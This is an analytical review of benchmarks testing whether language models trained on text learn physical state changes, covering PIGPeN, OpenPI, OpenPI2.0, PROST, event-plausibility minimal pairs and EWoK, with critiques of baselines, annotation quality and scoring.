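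A sum of weights works poorly when two objects are involved, as they usually are in PIGPeN. If a robot throws a pillow while a ceramic mug sits on the table, and the question is about the mug, the toy classifier matches "throws", "ceramic" and "mug" and again gives 73%. Longer sequences can help, since "throws the pillow" can get its own negative weight, but only if that phrase is in the training examples. Spiliopoulou and colleagues don't report how long their sequences were, or how the classifier learned which object the question was about.

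Even with this handicap, the baseline scores 87.9, so only the gap between that and the text models' scores of about 94 could be evidence of what pre-training adds. The gap is about six points, but each text model makes about half as many mistakes as the baseline: about 120 misses and false alarms for every 1,000 real changes, compared with about 240.

### Whether the six points come from pre-training

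Spiliopoulou and colleagues included the baseline partly to measure the benefit of pre-training, and they credit the text models' advantage to "the information they have previously seen". This is plausible, but the comparison can't establish it, because RoBERTa differs from a logistic regression in much more than its pre-training. RoBERTa is a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, and has about 123 million parameters. It processes words in order and in relation to each other, so it can learn that the robot threw the pillow and that the question is about the mug, which a sum of word weights can't do in general. A transformer might be able to learn this from the labelled examples alone, without pre-training.

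The scores for single attributes suggest that better reading of the sentence accounts for a good part of the six points. The text models gain 11 to 15 points on breakage, where facts about the world should matter most, because text contains plenty of evidence that ceramics are fragile and pillows are not. But they also gain 12 to 13 points on distance, where there is much less to know. An object's distance changes when the robot throws it or picks it up, and the main difficulty is keeping track of which object that was. If the advantage came mostly from facts about the world, the gain should be clearly larger on breakage than on distance.

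The breakage scores also depend on few objects. The no-change baseline gets 94.8% on this attribute, so about 5% of the objects in the original test set break, or roughly 100. If the retest used the same test set, the n-gram baseline makes about 40 mistakes on breakage, T5 about 20 and RoBERTa about 10. The improvement over the n-gram baseline is too large to be due to chance, but the order of RoBERTa, PIGLeT and T5 could well be.

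The obvious control is a transformer with RoBERTa's design that starts from random weights and trains only on the labelled descriptions. Neither the paper's main results nor its appendix includes one. The closest experiment, on a related task, is in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* by Li, Nye and Andreas (2021). They studied T5 and BART, a similar text model, using descriptions of people pouring and mixing coloured liquids in beakers and transcripts of a simple text adventure game. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to recover the state of each object at the end of the text.

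With pre-trained models, the probe recovered the complete state of about 75% of the beakers. With networks trained only on the beaker texts, without pre-training, the best result was 62.8%. Assuming that nothing had changed gives 62.7%, so these networks had learned almost nothing about the final states. In the game, the figures were 95% to 97% with pre-training and 81.2% without it, compared with 74.1% for assuming no change.

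This is fairly strong evidence that pre-training on text helps a transformer keep track of objects, since the networks with and without pre-training had the same design. But it doesn't apply directly to the retest. Li and colleagues trained their networks to predict the next piece of text and gave them no labels for the state of the beakers, whereas RoBERTa and T5 were trained on thousands of labels for what changed. With that many labels, a network without pre-training might do considerably better.

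RoBERTa without pre-training might also score below the logistic regression, which has far fewer parameters. According to *Visualizing and Understanding the Effectiveness of BERT* (2019), fine-tuning Google's BERT, the model on which RoBERTa is based, usually works much better than training the same network from random weights, especially on small datasets. A few thousand descriptions is a small dataset for a network with over 100 million parameters. If RoBERTa did score below the logistic regression, the six points would understate how much a transformer benefits from pre-training.

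Even a large gap between a pre-trained and an untrained RoBERTa wouldn't show that knowledge about mugs had carried over from web text. *Downstream Datasets Make Surprisingly Good Pretraining Corpora* (2022) reports that networks pre-trained from random weights on only the text of their later task did better on 7 of 10 datasets than standard models pre-trained on large general collections. Those networks' benefit from pre-training can't have come from facts in a large collection, because they were never trained on one. Pre-training seems to make it easier for a network to learn later, whatever the text was about.

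A further control for the simulated house would be to train a network to predict missing words in the PIGPeN descriptions, with no other text, and then train it on the labels. If it matched RoBERTa's 93.9, knowledge from general text would be unnecessary for this test. If it fell well short, especially on breakage, the explanation that Spiliopoulou and colleagues prefer would be much more plausible. The experiment would take little compute, since the descriptions would fit in a short book.

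### Comparing the retest with the 2021 scores

T5-Base scored 53.9 in the first experiment and 94.1 in the second. The lower score may reflect how the first experiment formulated the task, but Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that the two figures aren't directly comparable. They still take the small gap between PIGLeT and the text models as a sign of how much the formulation matters.

PIGLeT scored 81.1 on the old scale and 94.4 on the new one, which shows how different the scales are. T5 also no longer has to write out long lists of values, choose among eight size bands, or copy dozens of unchanged attributes. The retest made all of these changes at once, and any of them could have helped T5.

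To find out how much the scoring alone contributed, someone could compare the lists T5 wrote for the 2021 experiment with the pre-states, see which attributes T5 predicted would change, and calculate F1 on the same 14 attributes. A score near 94 would mean that T5 was already predicting the right attributes in 2021 and lost its points on the exact values. A much lower score would mean that the new question or the new training data made the difference.

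The retest may well have used different training data from the 2021 study. Spiliopoulou and colleagues say that the dataset has about 5,000 training examples, but Zellers and colleagues trained their models on only 500 described transitions. Three workers described each transition, and each transition involves up to two objects, so 500 transitions yield at most 3,000 description-object pairs, too few to match the reported figure. Dagan and colleagues divide the 2,000 described transitions differently, with 1,000 for training and 500 each for validation and testing. This division would give up to 6,000 training pairs, and fewer if some transitions involve only one object, so it could account for the 5,000 examples. If the retest used it, the text models learned from twice as many described transitions as T5 had in 2021.

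How the retest split its data matters even more for the 30 withheld object types, which accounted for nearly all of PIGLeT's lead in 2021. The retest reports a single score for all objects. If its training examples still excluded the 30 types, T5 and RoBERTa performed very well on objects that never appeared in their labeled data, and the result is stronger than the paper suggests. If the training examples included those types, the retest left out the part of the problem on which T5 had done worst.

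One remark by Spiliopoulou and colleagues suggests the less impressive possibility. They attribute all their models' high scores to the dataset having few attributes and objects, so that "the training set covers a large subset of the possible configurations". That explanation is hard to reconcile with a test made up mostly of withheld objects. Reporting scores separately for familiar and withheld objects would settle the question. It would also test whether a text-only model does well on familiar objects and badly on new ones, as Ma and Narayanan's argument implies.

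### What the simulator taught the text models

Spiliopoulou and colleagues say in their introduction that "language by itself provides enough information" to predict the effects of events in current datasets. But the models in the retest had more than language, because every label they trained on, including whether a thrown mug broke, came from THOR. The retest therefore tests them under condition (b), text pre-training plus labelled outcomes.

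T5-Base learned from a small number of outcomes with descriptions, while PIGLeT learned from a very large number without descriptions and some with them. The small number was enough for predicting which attributes change. This counts against the explanation that Zellers and colleagues gave for T5's low scores, that models trained only on internet text struggle to adapt to grounded situations, because T5-Base adapted to this one without any simulator log and without seeing the pre-state. But PIGLeT also predicts the new values, and the retest gives no reason to think that a text model could learn to do that equally well from the same examples.

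It also provides no evidence about condition (a), in which a model answers from its pre-training alone, because all the text models in the table were fine-tuned. Spiliopoulou and colleagues tested models without fine-tuning, including GPT-3 with a few worked examples in the prompt, but only on the how-to articles. The only such result for the simulated house is still GPT-3's low score from 2021, which was probably due to the answer format.

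Spiliopoulou and colleagues are more careful in their discussion of the results than in their introduction. They limit their conclusion to similar datasets and write that "the importance of physical interactions remains an open question", to be tested on more realistic and challenging data. In the final section, they add that such tests should include a fair comparison with language-only models.

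## Everyday instructions: the OpenPI dataset

Spiliopoulou and colleagues also tested text models on OpenPI, a collection of ordinary how-to articles annotated with the changes each step causes. The models scored much lower than they had on the simulated house. T5-Base's micro-F1 fell from 94.1 to 51.4, and no model scored above 23.5 on attributes it hadn't trained on. The low scores are partly due to the dataset, because its annotations leave out many real changes and include many doubtful ones. This makes them weaker evidence that text models do badly with realistic language.

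### From articles to state changes

For *A Dataset for Tracking Entities in Open Domain Procedural Text*, Tandon, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2020) paid crowd workers to write down what changes at each step in 810 WikiHow articles, which give instructions for everyday tasks. Workers could list up to six changes per step, using a template that recorded an object, one of its attributes, and the attribute's values before and after the step. They could pick the attribute from a list of 51 or make up their own. Four workers annotated each article, two of whom also saw its illustrations. Other workers then voted on whether each change was valid, which removed about a tenth of them and left 29,928 changes across 4,050 steps.

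One of the articles explains how to keep car windows free of fog by rubbing them with a potato. These are some of the annotated changes for its first two steps.

| Step | Object | Attribute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut a raw potato in half | Potato | Shape | Whole | Half |
| | Knife | Cleanness | Clean | Dirty |
| | Knife | Wetness | Dry | Moist |
| Rub the cut side on the window | Window | Transparency | Fogged | Partially clear |
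| | Window | Stickiness | Smooth | Sticky |

The first step doesn't mention a knife, so to predict that one gets wet, a reader has to know that people cut potatoes with knives and that raw potatoes are moist inside. The labels can be imprecise. In the last row, "smooth" isn't really a degree of stickiness, and another worker could reasonably have called the attribute "texture".

### What makes it harder than the simulated house

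A PIGPeN description is short, and its writer had seen the outcome and was trying to make it predictable. In OpenPI, the context for a step is all the earlier text in the article, which was written for people who already know how kitchens and cars work. Tandon and colleagues cite an estimate that a text states only about 12% of what readers understand from it. The names of about 40% of the objects that change in OpenPI don't appear in the text. The text mentions some of these objects by other names, but most are things a reader takes for granted, such as containers, work surfaces and cooking tools.

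OpenPI's attribute vocabulary is also much larger than PIGPeN's, which has 14 attributes in the 2022 version of the task. The workers added 577 attribute names of their own, including "saltiness" and "tightness", to the 51 on the list. Each step has about seven annotated changes on average.

OpenPI's reference answers also come from a different source. THOR recorded what happened to each simulated mug, whereas OpenPI's workers wrote down what they expected to happen, without carrying out the instructions. A score on OpenPI therefore measures how well a model agrees with people's expectations. A model gets credit for predicting that rubbing a potato on a window will make it clearer, even if the trick doesn't work. Comparing models with people is still useful for this dispute, because half of the workers saw only the text, as the models do, but had physical experience with things like knives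 and potatoes.

Spiliopoulou and colleagues made the task easier by asking the same question as on PIGPeN. The question names the object, so the model doesn't have to identify the knife on its own.

### The 2022 scores

All the models in the table were trained on text, and the scores are micro-F1. The "familiar" attributes are the 51 on the original list. The "unfamiliar" ones are the 41 that remained of the workers' own attributes after Spiliopoulou and colleagues removed rare names and merged synonyms. The paper calls these out-of-domain because the fine-tuned models never learned to predict them.

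| Model | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| T5-Base, all attributes listed in a fixed set | 51.4 | 2.2 |
| T5-Base, attributes in random groups | 51.4 | 19.3 |
| RoBERTa-large, no attributes named | 49.6 | Cannot answer |
| RoBERTa-base, one attribute at a time | 46.6 | 23.5 |
| GPT-3, ten examples in the prompt | 29.7 | 17.7 |
| GPT-2, the dataset's original baseline | 19.1 | Not tested |
| RoBERTa-large, no fine-tuning | 5.9 | 4.6 |

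The F1 gap between GPT-2 and T5 looks larger than it should. Tandon and colleagues had fine-tuned GPT-2 to write out complete changes, including the object, without a list of attributes to choose from. About half of the changes it named were in the annotations (a precision of 49.8), close to T5's 52.8 with random groups. GPT-2's F1 is low because it found only 11.8% of the annotated changes, and it was not asked about most of the objects.

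RoBERTa without fine-tuning tests text pre-training alone, condition (a), but the result is uninformative. It caught 63% of the real changes by predicting changes far too often, and only about 3% of its predicted changes were real. Random predictions would be right about 2% to 4% of the time, because most events change one or two of an object's attributes. A small version of GPT-3 did about as badly when given one attribute at a time. The full-sized GPT-3, which was given all the attributes at once, did much better, so at least some of this failure comes from the question format and the size of the model.

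### Common and rare attributes

The training data contain 4,505 changes of location but only 63 of hardness and 53 of distance. To find out how much this imbalance matters, Spiliopoulou and colleagues ranked the attributes by how often they occur in training and by how well each model predicts them. They then calculated the rank correlation between the two, where 1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.82 for RoBERTa with no attributes named, 0.80 for RoBERTa with one attribute at a time, and 0.51 for T5 with all of them listed.

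The results on rare attributes are some evidence that knowledge from pre-training helps, although such high correlations might suggest that the models learned the consequences of actions from the labels and little from pre-training. RoBERTa without attribute names scored zero on attributes with fewer than 100 training examples, while the two models that saw the names scored fairly well on some of them. Without the names, 63 examples are too few to learn which position in the output stands for hardness. A model that reads the word "hardness" can use what it learned about the word in pre-training. The evidence is limited because the comparison also involves different models.

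Rare attributes may also be harder for reasons unrelated to training. An attribute is rare in OpenPI partly because few workers thought to mention it. Such omissions would also leave more gaps in the test annotations, which would lower every model's score.

### New attributes

T5's results show that a low score on new attributes can be misleading. When trained with a fixed list of attributes, T5 scored 2.2 on unfamiliar ones because it kept naming attributes from that list. Training on random groups of attributes raised this score to 19.3 and left its score on familiar attributes unchanged. Both versions had the same pre-training and the same labelled changes, so most of the original failure came from a tendency T5 learned in fine-tuning.

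Spiliopoulou and colleagues then divided the 41 unfamiliar attributes by whether they resemble a familiar one, as "width" resembles "length" and "hydration" resembles "wetness". RoBERTa, asked about one attribute at a time, scored 29.4 on the 21 that do and 13.6 on the 20 that don't. They conclude that the model understands the attributes' names but struggles to apply what it has learned to an entirely new kind of change. If Ma and Narayanan's argument is right, a model that continues familiar patterns should produce roughly this result.

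But the two groups also differ in other ways. The attributes without a relative include "pain", "documentation", "emotional state" and "age", which are hard to judge from a set of instructions, and some are hardly physical. Some of the matches are also loose, such as "safety" with "speed".

GPT-3 was not fine-tuned on the familiar attributes, so unfamiliarity should have affected its scores much less. Its score still fell by 40% on the unfamiliar attributes, from 29.7 to 17.7, while RoBERTa's fell by 50%. The examples in GPT-3's prompts may have given it some practice with the familiar attributes, which would explain part of the drop. The rest must come from the unfamiliar attributes being harder to predict or worse annotated, which would also lower the fine-tuned models' scores.

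New topics seem to lower scores less than new attributes do. When Tandon and colleagues kept all health articles out of the training data, GPT-2 scored 15.7 on them, close to its 17.1 on the other topics. These scores use a version of F1 that gives partial credit for overlapping words.

### Ignorance or bad annotations

Spiliopoulou and colleagues manually examined the errors their two best models made on unfamiliar attributes. The table gives the percentage of errors of each kind.

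| What happened | T5, random groups | RoBERTa, one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| The prediction was correct but missing from the annotations | 41.5 | 25.4 |
| The change was possible for the object but wrong in this context | 7.6 | 6.5 |
| The change made no sense for the object | 2.7 | 20.7 |
| The model predicted no change | 48.2 | 47.4 |

When T5 predicted a change that was scored as wrong, the prediction was actually right about four times out of five (41.5 out of 51.8). For RoBERTa, it was right about half the time. For the step of soaking dried beans overnight, T5 answered "softness" but the annotation for the beans was "hydration", so T5 lost points for both a false alarm and a missed change. For the step of cutting the corner off a packet of yeast, T5 answered "contents" and "width", but the only annotated change was in the packet's "resistance".

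Bad annotations can also raise a model's score. For the step "Drink a glass of hot milk", a worker recorded a change in the body's thermal conductivity. The worker presumably meant temperature, since hot milk doesn't change how well a body conducts heat. T5 gave the same answer and got credit for it.

These results are hard to reconcile with Tandon and colleagues' own check, in which a judge asked to add missing changes found only 8.5% more. The likely explanation is that the judge, like the workers, listed whatever changes came to mind, while the models had to consider 41 attributes for every object. Such a systematic search turns up changes that nobody would think to write down, so the answer key has reporting bias too.

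Nearly half of the errors are cases where the model predicted nothing, and missing knowledge is a more plausible explanation for these. But some of the changes it missed were not predictable. Wu, Li and Ji (2023), in *OpenPI-C*, had crowd workers recheck the dataset and found that about 32% of the annotated changes can't be reliably inferred from the text. For example, in an article on improving your aim, the step about keeping your hand steady is annotated with the lungs going from full to empty. About 15% of the texts aren't procedures, and one of these is a list of unconnected tips for a more enjoyable train journey.

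If a third of the annotated changes are unpredictable, a perfect reader would find about 68% of them. With no false alarms, its F1 would be about 81, or lower if the annotations left out some of its correct predictions. This is only a rough ceiling for the 2022 scores, because Spiliopoulou and colleagues cleaned up some of the annotations and asked an easier question. But T5's score of 51.4 looks considerably better if the highest possible score is 80 or lower rather than 100.

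A model trained on such data can also learn to produce unsupported changes. Wu and colleagues removed the doubtful material, which cut the number of changes by more than 40%, and trained the same model on both versions. In 50 procedures, the model trained on the original data produced 749 changes that the text didn't support, compared with 393 for the model trained on the cleaned data. Their filter may also have removed some legitimate inferences. Many people breathe out before they shoot or throw, so the rejected change about the lungs may have been legitimate.

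### The missing word-count baseline

The 2022 results for OpenPI don't include an n-gram baseline, so there is no margin to compare with the six points on PIGPeN. That margin would be more interesting on OpenPI, because the wording varies more and a verb determines less of the outcome.

The counts in the paper's appendix allow a crude estimate of how well a rule would score if it predicted a change of location for every object and nothing else. Location accounts for 803 of about 2,720 annotated changes in the test set, so the rule would have a recall of 30%. If each object has 1.5 annotated changes on average, in line with the paper's remark that most events affect one or two attributes, the rule would make about 1,800 predictions, with a precision of 44% and an F1 of about 35. It would do worse if the test also includes objects that don't change.

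So a rule that ignores the text might beat GPT-3's 29.7, which makes that score weak evidence of any knowledge about events. T5's 51.4 is well above the rule's score, but an n-gram classifier could learn the same rule and improve on it, for instance by associating "heat" with temperature and "rinse" with wetness. Pre-training therefore probably explains less than 16 points of T5's score.

### Repairing the names

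In the original version of the task, where a model writes out complete changes, exact-match scoring can also reject an answer because of its wording. For a step about keeping a boat steady, GPT-2 wrote that the stability of the "craft" was "wobbling" beforehand. This failed on exact match because the annotation used "boat" and "rocking".

This problem makes some later scores almost meaningless as measures of knowledge. Li and Huang (2023), in *Understand the Dynamic World*, tested GPT-4 on the full test set without fine-tuning, and its best exact-match F1 was 1.25. The smallest GPT-2, fine-tuned on OpenPI, scored 4.13, and their own system, a fine-tuned T5 with access to a database of common-sense facts, scored 7.84. GPT-2 very probably beat GPT-4 because fine-tuning had trained it to phrase things as OpenPI's workers do, not because it had more knowledge of potatoes and car windows. Li and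 Huang also found real mistakes in GPT-4's answers, such as predicting a smell of flowers when asked about baking bread.

*OPENPI2.0* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tries to fix the naming problem. It uses GPT-3.5 to group different names for the same thing, such as "coffee maker" and "espresso machine", and to add more paraphrases, so that a model gets credit for any name in the group. It also rates how important each object is to the task. The new version covers only the 55 procedures of the development set.

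In a sample that Zhang and colleagues checked, 83.3% of the added paraphrases for objects were correct, but only 59.4% of those for attributes, so a model can now get credit for some wrong answers. More importantly, they left the annotated changes as they were. OpenPI2.0 includes more ways of saying that the beans absorbed water, but if no worker wrote that they became softer, a model that predicts it still loses points.

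The table shows results for three models, each given one worked example in the prompt. The first two columns give F1 scores for naming which attributes of which objects change, counting paraphrases as correct. The last column gives the percentage of exact matches when the model is given the object and attribute and has to supply the values before and after the change.

| Model | Changes over the whole procedure | Changes at each step | Values |
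|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 45.0 | 15.5 | 22.5 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 24.9 | 3.9 | 7.4 |
| LLaMA 65B | 17.4 | 6.0 | 10.2 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that these models are "far from competent". Their hand check of 20 procedures is more favorable to the best one, text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022. They judged that 82.3% of its predicted changes were correct. It correctly predicted 585 changes and missed 383, so it found about 60% of the real changes. (The paper gives a much lower percentage for missed changes, which doesn't follow from these counts.) These figures correspond to an F1 of about 70, compared with an automatic score of 15.5 for individual steps.

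This is some of the best evidence so far about condition (a), because text-davinci-003 had seen only one labelled example of the task. When it predicted that something would change, it was usually right. In its 106 clearest mistakes, it named an attribute that applies to the object but doesn't change, such as the size of a blackboard eraser when someone buys it. Only 14 of its predictions were nonsense. GPT-3.5-turbo did worse, at 59.4% correct, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to its weaker grasp of the instructions and the example.

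A model may also be able to predict a change when asked about it, but fail to use it when answering another question. Zhang and colleagues described someone who enters a dark room on a freezing, windy night, hangs a lit torch near the window and then opens the window. GPT-3.5-turbo answered that she could now see very well because the window would let in natural light. When asked beforehand how the window, the wind and the flames would change, it answered that the flames might flicker, and then gave a lower rating for how well she could see. On a larger set of similar questions, listing the changes first raised the test score only slightly, from 0.362 to 0.370.

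### Later tests on recipes and other procedures

Nobody appears to have published scores for the leading models of 2026 on OpenPI or OpenPI2.0. The results above come from models that are at least three years old, so they are weak evidence of what current systems can do. *Grid-Bench* (October 2026), which tests rule-governed changes on grids, still cites OpenPI as an example of inferring consequences from ordinary language, but its own tasks state the rules.

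ProPara, a related test, gives a partial update. It asks where things are, and whether they exist, at each stage of a scientific process described in a paragraph. Fine-tuning on labelled outcomes still helped more than using a much larger model. According to *Order-Based Pre-training Strategies for Procedural Text Understanding* (2024), small models given extra training on the order of steps and then fine-tuned beat GPT-3.5 on every measure when GPT-3.5 had one example in its prompt, and on three of four measures when it had three.

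By 2025 the difference was smaller. *A Highly Clean Recipe Dataset with Ingredient States Annotation* (Toyooka, Aizawa and Yamakata, 2025) annotates 100 professionally edited Japanese recipes with the state of every ingredient after each step. The paper asks models which earlier step an instruction refers to, whether an ingredient is still untouched, and which of the items on the counter now contain it. Guessing averages about 35% over the three tasks. Without fine-tuning, the text model Qwen-2.5-72B averaged 75.5%, and GPT-4o, which was also trained on images, averaged 82.4%. After fine-tuning on only 60 of the recipes, Qwen reached 81.5%, and Swallow-3.1-70B, a Japanese model of similar size, reached 83.7%.

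These scores are much higher than any on OpenPI, partly because the questions have definite answers. The questions are also narrower. A model can identify which bowl contains the soy sauce by tracking what went where, which requires no knowledge of what heat does to soy sauce.

Toyooka and colleagues report that models have trouble when a cook throws away or divides an ingredient. Their example comes from a version of Qwen that was also given a photograph of the finished dish. In the recipe, the cook discards the oil from a pan and then makes a sauce in the same pan. The model answered that the sauce contains oil, which is wrong according to the answer key. But some oil stays in a pan after it is poured out, so the model's answer is arguably more physically accurate.

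Newer tests tend to ask more specific questions than OpenPI did. *FABLE* (2025) borrows eight methods that programmers use to trace how data move through code and applies them to written procedures. *Beyond Factual Knowledge* (2026) asks about single steps, such as where an object will go after someone performs a certain action on it. These questions avoid penalising a model for listing a change that no annotator listed, but they can't show whether it would have mentioned the knife unprompted. To find that out, it would be enough to give a current model the 20 procedures that Zhang and colleagues checked and have people judge its answers by hand.

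## Tests designed so that word statistics do not suffice

A language model may rate "the glass broke" as likely only because "glass" and "broke" often occur together in text. Such a model would correctly predict that a dropped glass breaks, but it would predict much the same for a glass that someone had set down gently. Associations like this one let a classifier with no pre-training score 88 on PIGPeN. To rule them out, researchers use *minimal pairs*, which are pairs of test sentences that differ only in one word or phrase that changes the correct answer. A model that relies only on the words the two sentences share gives both the same answer and gets one wrong.

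Most of the tests below involve no fine-tuning on the task, so they come closer to condition (a), text pre-training alone, than any test in the simulated house does.

### Most and least likely to break

*PROST* (Aroca-Ouellette, Paik and colleagues, 2021) contains 14 question templates about ten physical concepts, including breaking, rolling and stacking. In the breaking template, a person drops four objects from a balcony, and the model has to choose the one most likely to break. One is fragile (a bottle, egg, glass, mirror or plate) and the other three are sturdy (from a ball, coin, pen, pillow and shirt). In the reversed version, the model has to choose the object least likely to break from three fragile objects and one sturdy one. A model that picks the object most associated with the word "break" will do well on the first version and fail the second.

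Filling the templates in every possible way produced 18,736 questions, but they are less varied than that total implies. The 2,400 questions about breaking, for example, all use the same ten objects in different arrangements.

The models date from 2018 to 2020, and the largest has about 3 billion parameters. GPT-2's answer is whichever of the four options makes the sentence most probable when inserted into it. UnifiedQA is T5 fine-tuned on eight collections of reading and school-science questions, none of them from PROST. The table gives accuracy in percent for some of the models, where guessing would score 25.

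| Model | Stacking | Rolling | Breaking | Average over all concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.1 | 36.3 | 26.7 | 30.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 34.5 | 19.3 | 45.0 | 28.9 |
| ALBERT-XL | 30.2 | 28.2 | 17.8 | 31.8 |
| T5-3B | 34.7 | 31.5 | 33.8 | 33.3 |
| UnifiedQA-3B | 31.2 | 35.2 | 81.4 | 46.7 |

(The averages for T5 and UnifiedQA leave out sliding, because T5 splits the words "ice" and "frost" into pieces and the test needs single-piece answers.)

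Size made little difference to models without the extra fine-tuning. T5-3B has 48 times as many parameters as the smallest T5 but scored about six points higher. One ALBERT model did worse than a version a quarter of its size. The order of the options mattered far more. T5 was right 52.4% of the time when the correct object came first in the description and 1.9% of the time when it came third. Most of the models favoured the first or last object in the description.

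Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues conclude that more text is unlikely to improve models more than marginally, because people don't learn physical reasoning from text. In 2021, that was a reasonable conclusion from the scores on most of the concepts. The results on breaking, the concept closest to the mug, are more interesting than the averages.

RoBERTa-base's accuracy on breaking differed by 89.6 points between the "most likely" and "least likely" versions of the question. Its overall score was 45.0, so it got about 90% of one version right and almost none of the other. A model that can't tell fragile objects from sturdy ones could not produce this split. The natural explanation is that RoBERTa-base separated the two groups almost perfectly but chose a fragile object whichever question it was given, a pattern that can't be seen from the overall score alone.

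UnifiedQA-3B did much better. Its scores on the two versions of the question differed by only 13.4 points, at roughly 88% and 75%. The paper's list of templates partly swaps the questions on breaking and grasping, which looks like a printing error. If the scores were swapped too, this result would belong to grasping. Scores on breaking also rose with model size, from 27.1 to 36.5, 43.6 and 81.4 across the four UnifiedQA models. These models were trained only on text, so text was enough to answer both versions of the question about which objects break.

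It's less clear where that knowledge came from. The science questions may have taught UnifiedQA that glass is fragile. More likely, T5 had already learned this in pre-training, and practice with multiple-choice questions taught it to read the options and answer what was asked. T5 also had to fill in a blank, while UnifiedQA received a question with lettered answers.

Four of the other questions are about whether a dropped or thrown ball is moving towards the ground or the sky at a given moment. They belong to the concept "direction", along with twelve compass questions such as "A person is walking west. They turn left." One UnifiedQA model scored 83.3% on this concept. The published averages make sense only if each ball question counts as much as all twelve compass questions together, which would mean the model got every ball question right but only two of the compass questions. Four questions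 are too few to show much about gravity, and the two smallest UnifiedQA models got all sixteen direction questions wrong.

There is no human score to compare with these results. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues call the questions trivial for people, which seems right, but their nine human judges checked only the lists of objects. The judges agreed on just 94.6% of the decisions about which objects can break, roll and so on.

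### Impossible and unlikely events

Reversing the question still changes a word, so in *Event knowledge in large language models*, Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022) kept the words identical in most of their sentence pairs and swapped who does what to whom. Examples include "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher", or "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny". A model passes if it gives the plausible sentence a higher probability. Since both sentences contain the same words, word frequencies alone can't distinguish them.

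The swapped sentence usually describes something impossible in the first kind of pair, but in the second it describes something that is only unlikely. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each model preferred the plausible sentence. Guessing would score 50%.

| | Impossible alternative | Unlikely alternative |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 95 |
| MPT (30 billion parameters) | 97 | 84 |
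| RoBERTa | 98 | 78 |
| BERT | 95 | 77 |
| GPT-J | 93 | 75 |
| GPT-2 | 95 | 74 |
| Best pre-neural-style baseline | 90 | No better than guessing |

The baseline in the last row is the Structured Distributional Model, an older design built largely on records of which nouns occur with which verbs and in which role. It gets 90% on impossible events, because laptops, for example, hardly ever appear in text as buyers. The language models' near-perfect scores on these events are therefore little evidence that they learned more than such records contain. Their scores on unlikely events are better evidence, because the records did not help there and the language models still got about three-quarters or more right, with larger models doing steadily better.

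The perfect human score is partly due to how participants were selected. Kauf and colleagues excluded anyone whose ratings did not separate the possible events from the impossible ones by at least one point on a seven-point scale. They didn't apply this filter to the unlikely events, so the 95% human score on those is a fairer benchmark.

Whether a thrown mug breaks is a question of the second kind, because both outcomes are possible and a model has to judge how likely each one is. The comparison is loose because the unlikely events in the table involve two people, or at least two living things, and their descriptions don't include what happens afterwards. Kauf and colleagues argue from further comparisons that the difference between living and non-living things doesn't fully explain the gap.

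They also found that the models performed well when a sentence changed from active to passive, but less well when synonyms replaced its words, as in "The instructor purchased the computer". Synonyms would not affect a model whose output depended only on the event described.

### Two contexts and two targets

Swapping roles keeps the words the same but changes their order, and some orders are more common than others. A model could assign a higher probability to "The teacher bought" than to "The laptop bought" because the first phrase appeared more often in its training text. EWoK, a test that Ivanova and colleagues released in 2024 and published in revised form in 2025, addresses this by keeping the scored sentence the same and changing the text before it.

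Each item has two contexts and two targets, and each target fits only one of the contexts. Take this example:

- C₁: Someone dropped the ball.
- C₂: Someone lifted the ball.
- T₁: The ball is moving towards the ground.
- T₂: The ball is moving away from the ground.

To get the whole item right, a model has to satisfy two inequalities:

P(T₁ | C₁) > P(T₁ | C₂)

P(T₂ | C₂) > P(T₂ | C₁)

P(T₁ | C₁) is the probability that the model gives the first target after reading the first context. Each inequality compares a target with itself. The logarithm of this probability has two parts:

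log P(T | C) = log P(T) + log [P(T | C) / P(T)]

The first part is the target's own probability, which depends on its length and how common its words are. It is the same in both contexts, so it cancels. Only the second part, how much the context raises or lowers the target's probability, can affect the result. A model that ignores the context therefore produces a tie.

Some invented probabilities show the difference this makes:

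| Target | After "dropped" | After "lifted" |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the ground | 0.008 | 0.003 |
| Away from the ground | 0.001 | 0.002 |

This model passes because each target is more probable after its own context. But if asked where a lifted ball is going, it would answer "towards the ground", which has a probability of 0.003, against 0.002 for the correct phrase. It gives the more common phrase the higher probability in both contexts. EWoK's scoring deliberately ignores this mistake to test whether the context shifts the probabilities in the right direction. A pass is therefore weaker evidence than a correct answer to a plain question.

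The design also does not remove every word association. Suppose a program scores a target by adding up how strongly each of its words is associated with each word in the context. If "ground" occurs more often with "dropped" than with "lifted", both targets score higher after "dropped". The program then gets the first inequality right and the second wrong, so it does no better than guessing. To get both right, it needs an association between the words that change, either "dropped" with "towards" or "lifted" with "away". Ordinary text may well contain such associations.

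The first version of the test set has 4,374 items in 11 domains, some physical and some social. Its contexts and targets come from templates with slots for people, objects and places, so researchers can generate new versions if the originals appear in training data. Ivanova and colleagues tested 20 open models with 1.3 to 70 billion parameters and collected 12,480 human measurements for comparison.

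All 20 models did worse than people. They did best on social interactions and social properties, and worst on physical relations and spatial relations. The domains closest to the mug example (physical interactions, physical dynamics and material dynamics) fell in between. So the models had more trouble with where things are relative to one another than with what happens to them. This fits the expectation that text would be a better guide to social life than to physical facts, though we can't tell from the ranking alone whether a lack of experience explains it. Spatial questions also tend to require more steps. To work out which way someone is facing after turning left, a reader has to combine the turn with the starting direction, and can't get the answer from any single pair of words.

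Ivanova and colleagues also compared the models with a *bag-of-words* baseline, which treats a text as a collection of words and ignores their order. The models tended to be more accurate where this baseline did better, but human accuracy hardly followed it. If the items that suit the baseline were simply easier, people should have found them easier too, so the models probably get part of their score from associations of the "dropped" and "towards" kind. However, when people get nearly everything right, their accuracy varies too little for any baseline to explain much, which weakens this comparison.

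### How much text the knowledge needs

The BabyLM challenge has used EWoK since 2024. It is a yearly competition to train language models on roughly the amount of language a person hears while growing up. Entrants may use at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. The text the organisers supply is mostly everyday language: speech to children, children's stories, film subtitles, conversations and a simplified Wikipedia.

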